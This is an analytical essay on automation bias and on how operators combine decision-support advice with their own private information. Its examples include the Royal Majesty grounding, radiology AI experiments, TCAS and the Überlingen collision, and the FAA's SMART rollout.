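Approach controllers may be easier to test on real traffic. A controller could record doubts about whether a crew will slow down when told to, and radar would show whether the crew did. Leaving an extra mile behind the aircraft as a precaution would probably not affect what its crew does.

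## Whether operators use what they know once advice is on the screen

Private information improves a decision only if the operator still uses it after reading the advice. Operators sometimes trust a system over what they can see, or treat its advice as new evidence when it repeats something they already know. They may also misjudge which facts the system used.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

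Automation bias means following a system despite evidence against it. It can lead an operator to act on bad advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or to do nothing because the system has raised no alarm, which they call an error of omission. The grounding of a cruise ship in 1995 was mostly an error of omission.

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. Within an hour, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. The receiver chirped for a second, like a wristwatch alarm, and showed DR and SOL on its small screen. The autopilot kept following the estimates because its programming did not detect the change, according to a letter from the NTSB (1997). Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship west-south-west. The next evening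 it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The table follows the last three hours as told in NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

| Time | What people on the bridge could see | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
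| 19:20 | A radar target where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should be, hidden from view by glare | Told the master that the ship had passed the buoy |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights, which lookouts reported | Acknowledged the reports but took no action |
| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | Told the master he had seen it |
| Just after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead, which a lookout reported | Acknowledged the report but took no action |
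| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veering | Switched to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The ship aground | |

The red lights were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which are about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from them. The second officer, who had taken over the watch at 20:00, later said he had reported seeing the buoy, though he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and because the radar might have failed to pick it up. Two fishing boats had also noticed a cruise ship where such ships rarely went, and one radioed her. It is unclear whether the second officer heard the call, which the US Coast Guard thought did not sound urgent.

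A second receiver, Loran-C, used signals from radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with what happened at 19:20, when he mistook another buoy for the first one, which was about 15 miles away.

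The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, object that this explains little, because the crew's trust made sense at the time. GPS had worked well for years. On this ship, the GPS position used to drop out for a few minutes at a time, which made the map on the radar screen jump. Moving the antenna four months earlier had largely fixed that, and the crew had come to assume that a steady map was correct.

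Even so, the cues should have counted for more together than they did separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the officer starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the GPS is badly wrong. If the red lights are 100 times as likely when the ship is off course, seeing them raises the chance to 9%. If a missing buoy is ten times as likely, it then raises the chance to 50%, which is more than enough reason to check the Loran-C. But an officer who has already dismissed the lights starts again from 1 in 1,000, and the missing buoy raises the chance to only 1%.

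The displays also seemed to confirm one another. The officers plotted GPS positions on the paper chart, and the radar map and autopilot used the same GPS data. The autopilot also calculated the ship's position itself and would have sounded an alarm if its result differed from the GPS position. But it regularly updated its position from the GPS and estimated the ship's movement in the same way as the GPS did, so the two wrong positions always matched. When the master visited the bridge, he compared the chart with the radar map and found that they agreed, but both relied on the same GPS positions.

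### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator can make a similar mistake with advice that is perfectly sound. Suppose that one in ten patients like the one on the screen has a certain abnormality, so the odds are 1 to 9. The X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the abnormality. The patient's history, which the radiologist has and the system does not, is three times as common in them. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise unrelated, the odds are:

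1/9 × 4 × 3 = 12/9, or a probability of 57%

The system receives only the X-ray, so it reports odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. The radiologist has already used the X-ray and should stay at 57%. If she treats the advice as new evidence, she multiplies by four again:

12/9 × 4 = 48/9, or a probability of 84%

The table adds a second patient whose history points the other way and divides the odds by three.

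| | Correct probability | Probability with the X-ray counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| History supports the abnormality | 57% | 84% |
| History points against it | 13% | 37% |

If missing an abnormality is twice as bad as a false alarm, it is worth following up any patient with more than a 33% chance of having one. The first patient needs a follow-up with or without double counting, but double counting sends the second patient for a follow-up that the history should have ruled out. The radiologist took the history into account, but the X-ray evidence outweighed it because it was counted twice.

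### How radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 professional radiologists handle this problem, using chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information.

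One group of radiologists read each patient's X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Another group read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. Both designs let the researchers compare a radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without advice. They measured error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave and the verdict of five chest specialists.

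Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to their average error, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions did influence the radiologists, whose estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the predictions improved their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them worse when the AI was uncertain.

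Double counting can explain the harm. Suppose again that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and that the AI usually reports about an 80% chance of one when the signs are clear. A radiologist thinks she sees clear signs, but the AI reports only 30%. She should become less sure, because the AI analyzed the same image and would usually report a much higher number if the signs were clear. But if she treats its prediction as separate evidence, she becomes more sure, because 30% is well above the usual 10%.

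Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by how this mistake would affect them. The average error across the experiment was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Effect of treating the AI as separate evidence | Share of assessments | Change in error when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate in the right direction, but no further than it should go | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
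| Moves it in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel out, which is why the AI seemed to have no effect on average.

The researchers also compared several models of how the radiologists might have combined the evidence. The best fit was one in which they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, but also gave it too little weight:

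log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. With the radiologists' weights, the first patient in the earlier example would get a probability of 65%, much closer to the correct 57% than to 84%. The second would get 21% and avoid the needless follow-up. Giving the AI little weight reduces the error here because the AI adds no new information. But when the AI detects something on the X-ray that the radiologist missed, giving it little weight means the radiologist makes too little use of that finding.

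This experiment gives little support to the fear that operators make less use of their private information when they see advice. The benefit of the clinical history did not change significantly when radiologists also saw the AI's predictions. However, the five specialists had read the histories too, and radiologists who saw the same notes may have agreed with the specialists more often partly because of this, even where the notes were misleading.

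Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would usually do better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the AI. For one common type of finding, they calculate that radiologists should handle about half the cases if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. In an editorial publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician Eric Topol called for AI and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, most of the profession disagrees and still sees AI as an assistant.

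The case for separation depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. They had only a short introduction to the AI and 50 example cases, and might use it better after months of practice. About 48% of them already did better with it. In a 2024 analysis of the same experiment, experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. But Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

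### Not knowing what the system has already seen

The radiologists knew that the AI had seen only the X-ray, but child-abuse hotline screeners are often unsure what went into a risk score. Suppose a caller mentions that a child's older brother was once removed from home. If the score already reflects the removal and the screener raises her estimate because of it, she counts it twice. If she wrongly assumes that the score reflects it, she leaves it out of her estimate.

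The obvious remedy is to tell operators what the model lacks. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 664 people in the United States, who estimated the sale prices of houses with help from a model. The participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model used only five. It lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Without them, its accuracy was about 70%, compared with 81% for a version that had all eight facts.

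Each participant priced 12 houses for practice, learning the true price after each one, and then 12 more without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group received no information about the model's gaps, and another received a single notice at the start. The third received the same notice and, with every house, a reminder and yellow highlighting on the three facts missing from the model.

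| Condition | How much closer people's estimates were to the true price than the model's, on average |
|---|---|
| No prompts | $17,466 |
| Notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice and constant reminders | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither kind of prompt made people significantly more accurate than no prompt. The constant reminders changed how people reached their estimates. With them, participants who had spent a lot of time browsing houses for sale relied more on combining the model's figure with the missing facts. Without them, some of these participants largely ignored the model, and one gave its lack of information as a reason to disregard it.

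The notice at the start made less experienced people less accurate. They seem to have learned that something was missing without learning how much to adjust for it. Constant reminders removed this effect.

Adjusting is difficult, as the heating shows. It was one of the best predictors of price on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for the rating of materials and finish. Other inputs, such as the age of the house, may already have given the model most of the same information. An operator who sees that the model lacks the heating and adjusts fully for it would then count much of the same evidence twice. A list of missing inputs is useful only if the operator also knows how much each one adds to what the model already has.

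The experiment may have made the task too easy for prompts to help. People in every group discovered that bathrooms and materials mattered, since they had only eight facts to read and could learn from the true prices. Prompts might do more for a nurse or an officer with dozens of things to watch. But those operators would also have to judge their private information for themselves, while the participants saw theirs listed on the screen.

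The system, in turn, has no information about why an operator accepted or rejected its advice. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies this problem mathematically. In each round, a machine makes a recommendation, a person combines it with private information and chooses an action, and both learn how well the action worked. Over many rounds, the machine searches for the best of its possible rules for giving advice.

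If the machine and the person shared all their information and knew each other's possible rules, the machine could use each result to judge many rules at once. Its total loss from imperfect advice would then grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules. If the person has private information, the machine cannot work out what she would have done with different advice. In the worst case it has to try the rules one by one, and its loss grows with the square root of the number of rules. Going from a thousand possible rules to a million would raise the loss by about 40% in the first case and more than thirtyfold in the second. Learning can be much faster than this worst case when the machine and the person can each improve without knowing what the other is doing.

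### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Some operators notice when a score is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline where screeners sometimes saw an incorrect risk score. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the software had miscalculated some inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services.

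The screeners' behaviour changed after the tool arrived, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. An operator with strong automation bias would have followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones, especially when disagreeing meant extra work.

The screeners had the call itself and could also look up the correct history in the agency's records. The study therefore does not show that they relied on anything as subtle as a caller's tone of voice. Some may have noticed only that the score didn't fit the records. Noticing this is still useful, because the software had the wrong figures and could not detect the mistake by itself.

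Screeners overrode scores more often when the software had miscalculated them, but this doesn't show that the overrides protected children, because even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular child. The errors also arose by accident in everyday use, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

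Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It tested for complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

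The average combines different results, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is partly because an accurate system leaves few errors for people to correct by overriding it.

The combinations also tended to fall short on tasks that involved making a decision, as advisory systems do, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. But many laboratory experiments give the person and the AI the same information, so the person has no extra information to add. The average is therefore a poor guide to cases where the person has information the software lacks, such as when a nurse has seen the patient.

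The house-price experiment separates these two situations. The researchers withheld three useful facts from the model, and people using it outperformed it by a clear margin. In the radiology experiment, the AI and the radiologists both had the most important evidence, the X-ray, and the AI's help did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

The 2026 version of the radiology paper also suggests how much could be gained by combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' perfectly. The AI alone scored 0.85 on AUROC, a measure of accuracy, and a statistical combination of its predictions with those of radiologists who had seen the history scored 0.88. The radiologists could therefore add a modest amount, but their mistakes in combining the evidence were large enough to cancel it out.

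These mistakes need not be permanent. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse how people improve when they use the same kind of information repeatedly. In their example, a doctor predicts a patient's risk from up to three tests whose true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but she believes that the first has a weight of 0.8. The results are independent of each other and on a common scale, so her average squared error is the sum of the squared mistakes in the weights, with an unused test counting as a weight of zero:

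- With no tests: 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14
- With the first test, at the wrong weight: 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30
- With the first test, once she has learned its weight: 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05

The most informative test more than doubles the operator's error at first, then reduces it to about a third of its level without tests. A short experiment might measure only the increase. In the model, she eventually learns the true weight, which requires feedback that many operators never get.

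### When operators did use their knowledge

Neither professional experience nor available time explains why the screeners noticed wrong scores while the Royal Majesty's officers missed a wrong position. The chief officer had been at sea for 24 years, and the second officer had almost two hours between the first strange light and the grounding, far longer than most hotline calls last.

The two groups differed more in how they checked the system. The screeners could compare the score with the family's records, which showed the correct history even when the software had miscalculated it. The officers could have compared the GPS with the Loran-C, but they treated the Loran-C as a backup and plotted only GPS positions, so their hourly checks could not expose the fault. A second source helps only if the operator consults it and it doesn't share the system's error.

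The hotline screeners also had contrary evidence that was easier to interpret than the second officer's. A screener who finds earlier reports that the score doesn't seem to reflect has a specific reason to distrust it. The second officer saw a red light on the horizon, which could have been many things, and had to work out what it implied about a position that every display confirmed. The radiologists made good use of clinical history for a similar reason. It gave them facts about the patient that the X-ray could not show, and they didn't have to work out how much of it the AI had already taken into account.

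Finally, people seem to use their own knowledge more readily when they have seen the system make mistakes. Participants in the house-price experiment saw the model get prices wrong 12 times, by varying amounts, before the feedback stopped. The second officer had been on the Royal Majesty for less than six weeks, and everyone he worked with relied on the GPS. No experiment has compared these explanations directly, and the tasks differ in too many ways to show which matters most.

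## What a system can safely recommend on incomplete inputs

Operators catch some of a system's mistakes but follow others, so a designer cannot rely on them to correct unsafe advice. The designer has to ask what advice the system's inputs can support. Information missing from those inputs would change the best action in some cases but not in others.

### A threshold for the stand-on ship

In the crossing described earlier, the stand-on ship has held her course as Rule 17 requires, and the other ship has still not turned. Her officer can keep holding or turn to starboard. Suppose that holding costs 100 if the other ship fails to give way, because the ships may then collide. Turning costs 4 if the other ship would have given way, because it wastes time and may confuse the other crew. The remaining outcomes cost nothing. If p is the chance of non-compliance, the average costs are:

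holding: 100p

turning: 4(1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 4/104, or about 3.8%. Below that figure the officer should hold, and above it she should turn.

Now suppose that the software's data place p only somewhere between 1% and 10%.

| Chance that the other ship will not give way | Average cost of holding | Average cost of turning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3.8% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 3.6 |

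The best action changes within the range, so the data alone do not justify either recommendation.

A firm recommendation to turn would suit an unattended bridge but could lead an officer with more information to a worse decision. Software can always break the tie, and there are good reasons to choose turning if nobody knows anything else. The middle of the range is 5.5%, which favours turning. The expected loss from turning is at most 3 more than from holding, while the expected loss from holding can be 6.4 more than from turning. But suppose half of these ships have a 1% chance of non-compliance and half have a 10% chance, and the officer can tell them apart by a radio reply or the way they are steering. The average loss is 3.8 if the officer turns every time, and 2.3 if the officer holds for the first group and turns for the second.

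The threshold also depends on the penalty assigned to each outcome. If shallow water to starboard raised the penalty for a needless turn from 4 to 20, the threshold would rise to about 17%. Holding would then be best across the whole range, and the software could recommend it without a more precise estimate of p. In general, a system can safely recommend an action that is best for every value consistent with its data, provided the range includes the true value. A range calculated from the tracks of merchant ships may be far too narrow for a fishing boat. The officer may also disagree with the penalties the designer chose.

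### Other things to put on the screen

When the range extends to both sides of the threshold, the software can state the assumption behind its advice, for example "hold course, provided the other ship turns by 10:12". This is safe if the officer can check the assumption and still has time to act if it proves false. AIM's last-resort advice to Charlie, which puzzled some navigators, was conditional in this way. Stating an assumption that nobody on the bridge can check, such as that the other officer is awake, does little except shift the blame.

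The software can also ask the officer a question, such as whether the other crew has replied sensibly on the radio. A question is worth asking only if an answer could change the recommendation. When p is 5%, a reassuring answer would bring it below the threshold if that answer were at least about 1.3 times as likely from a ship that will give way as from one that will not. When p is one in three, the answer would have to be more than 12 times as likely, and few radio replies are that informative, so the software should recommend the turn without asking. It should also avoid questions about anything already in its inputs, or it may count the same evidence twice.

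Showing several options works if the list includes a good one and the officer has time to compare them. In the crossing, the display would need to show the outcome of each turn both if the other ship gives way and if it does not. The order matters too, because a hurried officer may treat the first option as the recommendation.

Software with an accurate chart can do the narrower task of checking whether a starboard turn would take the ship into shallow water, even if it doesn't know what the other crew is planning. But the officer may mistake a green tick beside the turn for approval of the whole manoeuvre.

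Withholding a recommendation is safe only if the operator can't mistake it for a sign that all is well. On the Royal Majesty and in the tower at LaGuardia, silence meant only that the software had not detected the danger. A system that has no recommendation should therefore display that fact and the reason for it while the operator still has time to decide.

A system that abstains only in hard cases gives the operator the hardest decisions, perhaps after a long period with little to do. Zhang and colleagues describe remote operators who supervise autonomous ships and take over when the software cannot resolve a situation. In their review, they found that unsafe human actions cluster in these handovers and in emergencies.

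### When no recommendation is better

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) analyses abstention mathematically. The system can recommend either of two actions or make no recommendation. A user with private information follows or ignores the advice, and decides alone if there is none.

In this model, advice matters only when it changes what the user would have done. The designer therefore needs to know how often the recommended action is right when the user would otherwise have done the opposite. This can differ greatly from how often the action is right overall.

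Take 100 encounters with identical inputs, in five of which the other ship will not give way. Without advice, officers turn in 20 of them, including four of the five dangerous ones, because they have noticed something. They hold in the other 80, one of which is dangerous. With the costs used above, the totals are:

| What officers do | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Decide without advice | 100 + (16 × 4) = 164 |
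| Always follow advice to turn | 95 × 4 = 380 |
| Always follow advice to hold | 5 × 100 = 500 |

Software acting alone should turn, since the 5% chance of danger is above the threshold for turning. But only 1.25% of the encounters in which officers hold course are dangerous, so advice to turn would mostly reverse good decisions. If officers always follow the advice, the software should not give any.

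Officers may follow advice selectively. Let κ be how many times as likely they are to comply when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. Advice to turn then pays if the share of wrong decisions among officers who would otherwise hold is at least:

4 / (100κ + 4)

If κ is 1, officers are equally likely to comply whether or not the recommendation is mistaken, and the formula gives the earlier 3.8%. If κ is 4, it gives 1%, and the software should recommend turning after all, because the officers who are right to hold will mostly ignore the recommendation. If κ is below 1, the software should abstain more often.

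McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a rule of this kind gives the best guaranteed result under their assumptions. They assume that advice never pushes users away from the recommended action, and that users decide at least as well when the system is silent as they would without it. The second assumption may not hold on a real ship's bridge, where officers who expect a warning may keep a poorer lookout. The designer also needs to know what would have happened after either decision, but when a ship turns early, nobody sees what would have happened if it had held its course.

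In one experiment, 1,083 people made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw each applicant's role, while the algorithm's input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Either piece of information alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. Participants also knew that every engineer was a good hire, but that only some of the sales and communications applicants were.

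| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants of that type | 76.2% |
| Best guess for the sales and communications applicants of that type | 81.6% |
| First kind of advice, withheld for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Second kind of advice, withheld for types B and C | 80.1% |

The first two algorithms differed only on type E applicants, whom the second advised against hiring. If people had always followed the second, they would have been right about 18 of the 25 applicants, one fewer than with the first. They did better with the second because they often ignored its advice about engineers, whom they already knew to be good, and its advice about everyone else was better.

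Both algorithms that sometimes abstained beat the first algorithm, but neither beat the second. A perfectly rational person would have made only one mistake in 25 with the last algorithm. Real participants were less reliable when they had to decide alone, and without advice they fell short of the 76% accuracy that the applicants' roles made possible. Abstention is therefore justified only if there is evidence that operators decide well by themselves. Operators also need to understand the system. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, and for this group the differences between algorithms were largely insignificant.

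### Choosing which facts to highlight

A display can show information without recommending anything, but it still has to leave some information out. Guo and Spiess's *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies software that reads a full record and picks a few facts to show for each case. It distinguishes naive users, who consider only the facts on the screen, from sophisticated users, who also consider why the software chose those facts.

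Suppose a patient has two test results, A and B, and the screen has room for one. The software could show A when both results are normal or both abnormal, and B when they differ. A doctor who knows this rule can always work out both results from the one shown. For example, if the screen shows that B is normal, A must be abnormal. A doctor who does not know the rule would see the normal B and feel reassured, unaware that the software left out an abnormal A.

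Guo and Spiess find that highlighting designed for sophisticated users can serve naive users arbitrarily badly, and an extreme design like this shows why. Finding the best design for sophisticated users can also take an impractical amount of computation. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive users, for example by highlighting whatever is most surprising about a case.

In a calculation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with showing the same facts every time. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because accurate facts can mislead. For instance, a large house suggests a high price even when it is cheap for some other reason. The users in this calculation were mathematical models, so it does not show how real people would respond.

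Users have no private information in Guo and Spiess's main model, though an extension covers the case where they do. Private information makes it harder to choose what to show an operator, because the most useful fact is the one that adds most to what she already knows. A nurse beside a pale patient needs a blood result she has not seen more than a reminder about his colour, but the software has no record of what she has noticed. Showing her the underlying facts, instead of a single risk score, at least lets her see which evidence she has already counted.

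### Why pilots must obey TCAS

Some advice works only if operators are not free to override it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, measures their distance from the delay in each reply and reads their altitude from the reply itself. If a collision appears imminent, it issues a resolution advisory, which typically tells the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots must follow the advisory even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

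The rules were less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his display. He noticed the danger late. The table is based on the reconstruction by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU.

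| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew follows it | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew continues into a descent |
| 29 | | Controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio | |
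| 8 | | TCAS advises a faster climb |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision if the 757 had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed. The TCAS advice would have prevented it if both crews had followed it. But the 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, whose screen did not show what TCAS had advised.

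Suppose each crew independently does the opposite of its advisory with probability q. They then move in the same direction whenever exactly one crew disobeys, which has a probability of:

2q(1 − q)

If q is 10%, this happens in 18% of encounters. Climbing or descending is safe only if the other aircraft does the opposite, so a crew that has information that TCAS lacks cannot safely use it to reverse the advice unless the other crew changes direction too. The earlier override arithmetic does not apply here, because it assumed that one operator's choice left everyone else's unchanged.

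TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot issue a resolution advisory against one that does not report its altitude. It also does not receive controllers' clearances, so it may issue an advisory when an aircraft is climbing fast towards another's altitude, even if the climbing crew is about to level off. Nor does it account for terrain, and ground-proximity and stall warnings take priority over its advisories. Pilots who follow TCAS therefore accept some unnecessary manoeuvres in return for predictable ones.

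After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that TCAS takes priority. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when one crew moves the wrong way. AIM and similar advisers at sea do not coordinate their advice between ships, as TCAS does between aircraft. Each calculates a manoeuvre for its own ship, so two officers who follow the advice could turn into each other's path. The COLREGs are supposed to coordinate the ships instead.

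### SMART and the limits of a narrower task

The FAA uses its new software for advance planning, not last-second collision avoidance. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that predicts congestion and suggests routes and departure times, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The software uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. SMART began work at three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026 and expanded nationwide on 10 November, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*.

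ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) explains that specialists at an office near Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command center, which passes them on across the country. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA as saying that local leaders can accept or decline the recommendations. The tool is meant for traffic managers, who manage the airspace as a whole. The chief executive of its developer, Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the AI does the math" but people make the decision.

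A bad forecast made hours ahead usually wastes time or fuel, and people can correct it before aircraft come close to each other, so missing information is easier to tolerate. ABC News reports that the FAA currently closes large rectangles of airspace around storms, even when there are gaps that aircraft could fly through, and that SMART is supposed to give a clearer picture. But Surakitbanharn and colleagues thought a route calculated from weather data would not account for whether a particular crew would accept such a gap. If a plan sends a stream of aircraft towards a gap and several crews refuse it, controllers have to find room for them at short notice.

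The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September and November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures do not show what the same specialists would have achieved without the tool. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the tool is meant to reduce delays rather than improve safety. However, the FAA says in its fact sheet that SMART helps controllers keep aircraft apart.

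Critics doubt that the people who must judge the system's recommendations are ready to do so. The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the system (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). In a letter published by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), lawmakers wrote that several sources said frontline safety workers had only days' notice of the launch or none. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, two dozen House Democrats said in November that they had still received no substantive proof of validation and asked for answers by the end of the month.

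Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as the cause. AVweb reports that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation should keep a software fault from reaching controllers' screens directly, but it does not protect against a plausible but poor plan that everyone along the chain approves.

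### What the rules require of human review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some hospital software in the United States from regulation as a medical device because a professional reviews its advice. To qualify, the software must support health professionals and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

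The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted these conditions strictly in its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support. Software for time-critical decisions did not qualify, partly because a clinician may not have time to review its reasoning. A list of options could qualify, but a single specific directive generally could not. The guidance also recommended telling users about missing or corrupted inputs. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations and said it would not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

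Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems rather than treating it as grounds for exemption from regulation. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate legislation covers marine equipment, so Article 14 does not directly govern a ship's collision-avoidance adviser.

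The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been developing a code for autonomous ships that will be voluntary at first. Zhang and colleagues report that the IMO scheduled adoption for May 2026, and that the draft covers human factors, risk assessment and connectivity. The IMO's four degrees of autonomy range from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous one. A ship whose officer uses an adviser like AIM is at the lowest degree, and the officer remains bound by the COLREGs.

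The FDA's approach deals most directly with time. A clinician's presence does not exempt software from FDA review if she cannot realistically check its advice. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override a system, but sets no minimum time for deciding whether to.

### Whether a person has time to review the advice

TCAS is designed for pilots to begin responding to a first advisory within about five seconds. That is enough time to start a climb but not to check whether the advice is right. The controller at LaGuardia took eight seconds to correct his own clearance. A person who must approve advice on this timescale will either follow it on trust or delay it.

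A ship's officer has more time. If the officer in the crossing wants to act seven minutes before the collision, a recommendation to turn that arrives 12 minutes before it leaves her five minutes for checking. She can look at the other ship's lights, compare the radar with the AIS data and consider whether there is room to starboard. If the recommendation arrives with seven minutes left, she has no time for these checks, although the screen still shows a button for rejecting it.

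Having time to check a system's output is not enough on its own, as the Royal Majesty's grounding showed. SMART's reviewers may have hours, but from an office near Washington they cannot hear a pilot in Florida refuse to fly between two storms. Local staff can, but they must also know the tool well enough to say when its plan is unrealistic.

Designers can test whether operators' review works by putting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions, with the same time limits and workload as a real shift, and counting how many wrong and right recommendations operators reject. If operators miss most of the errors, designers can have the system give its advice earlier or restrict it to a task that its inputs cover. If neither is possible, regulators should judge the system as if nobody were reviewing its recommendations.
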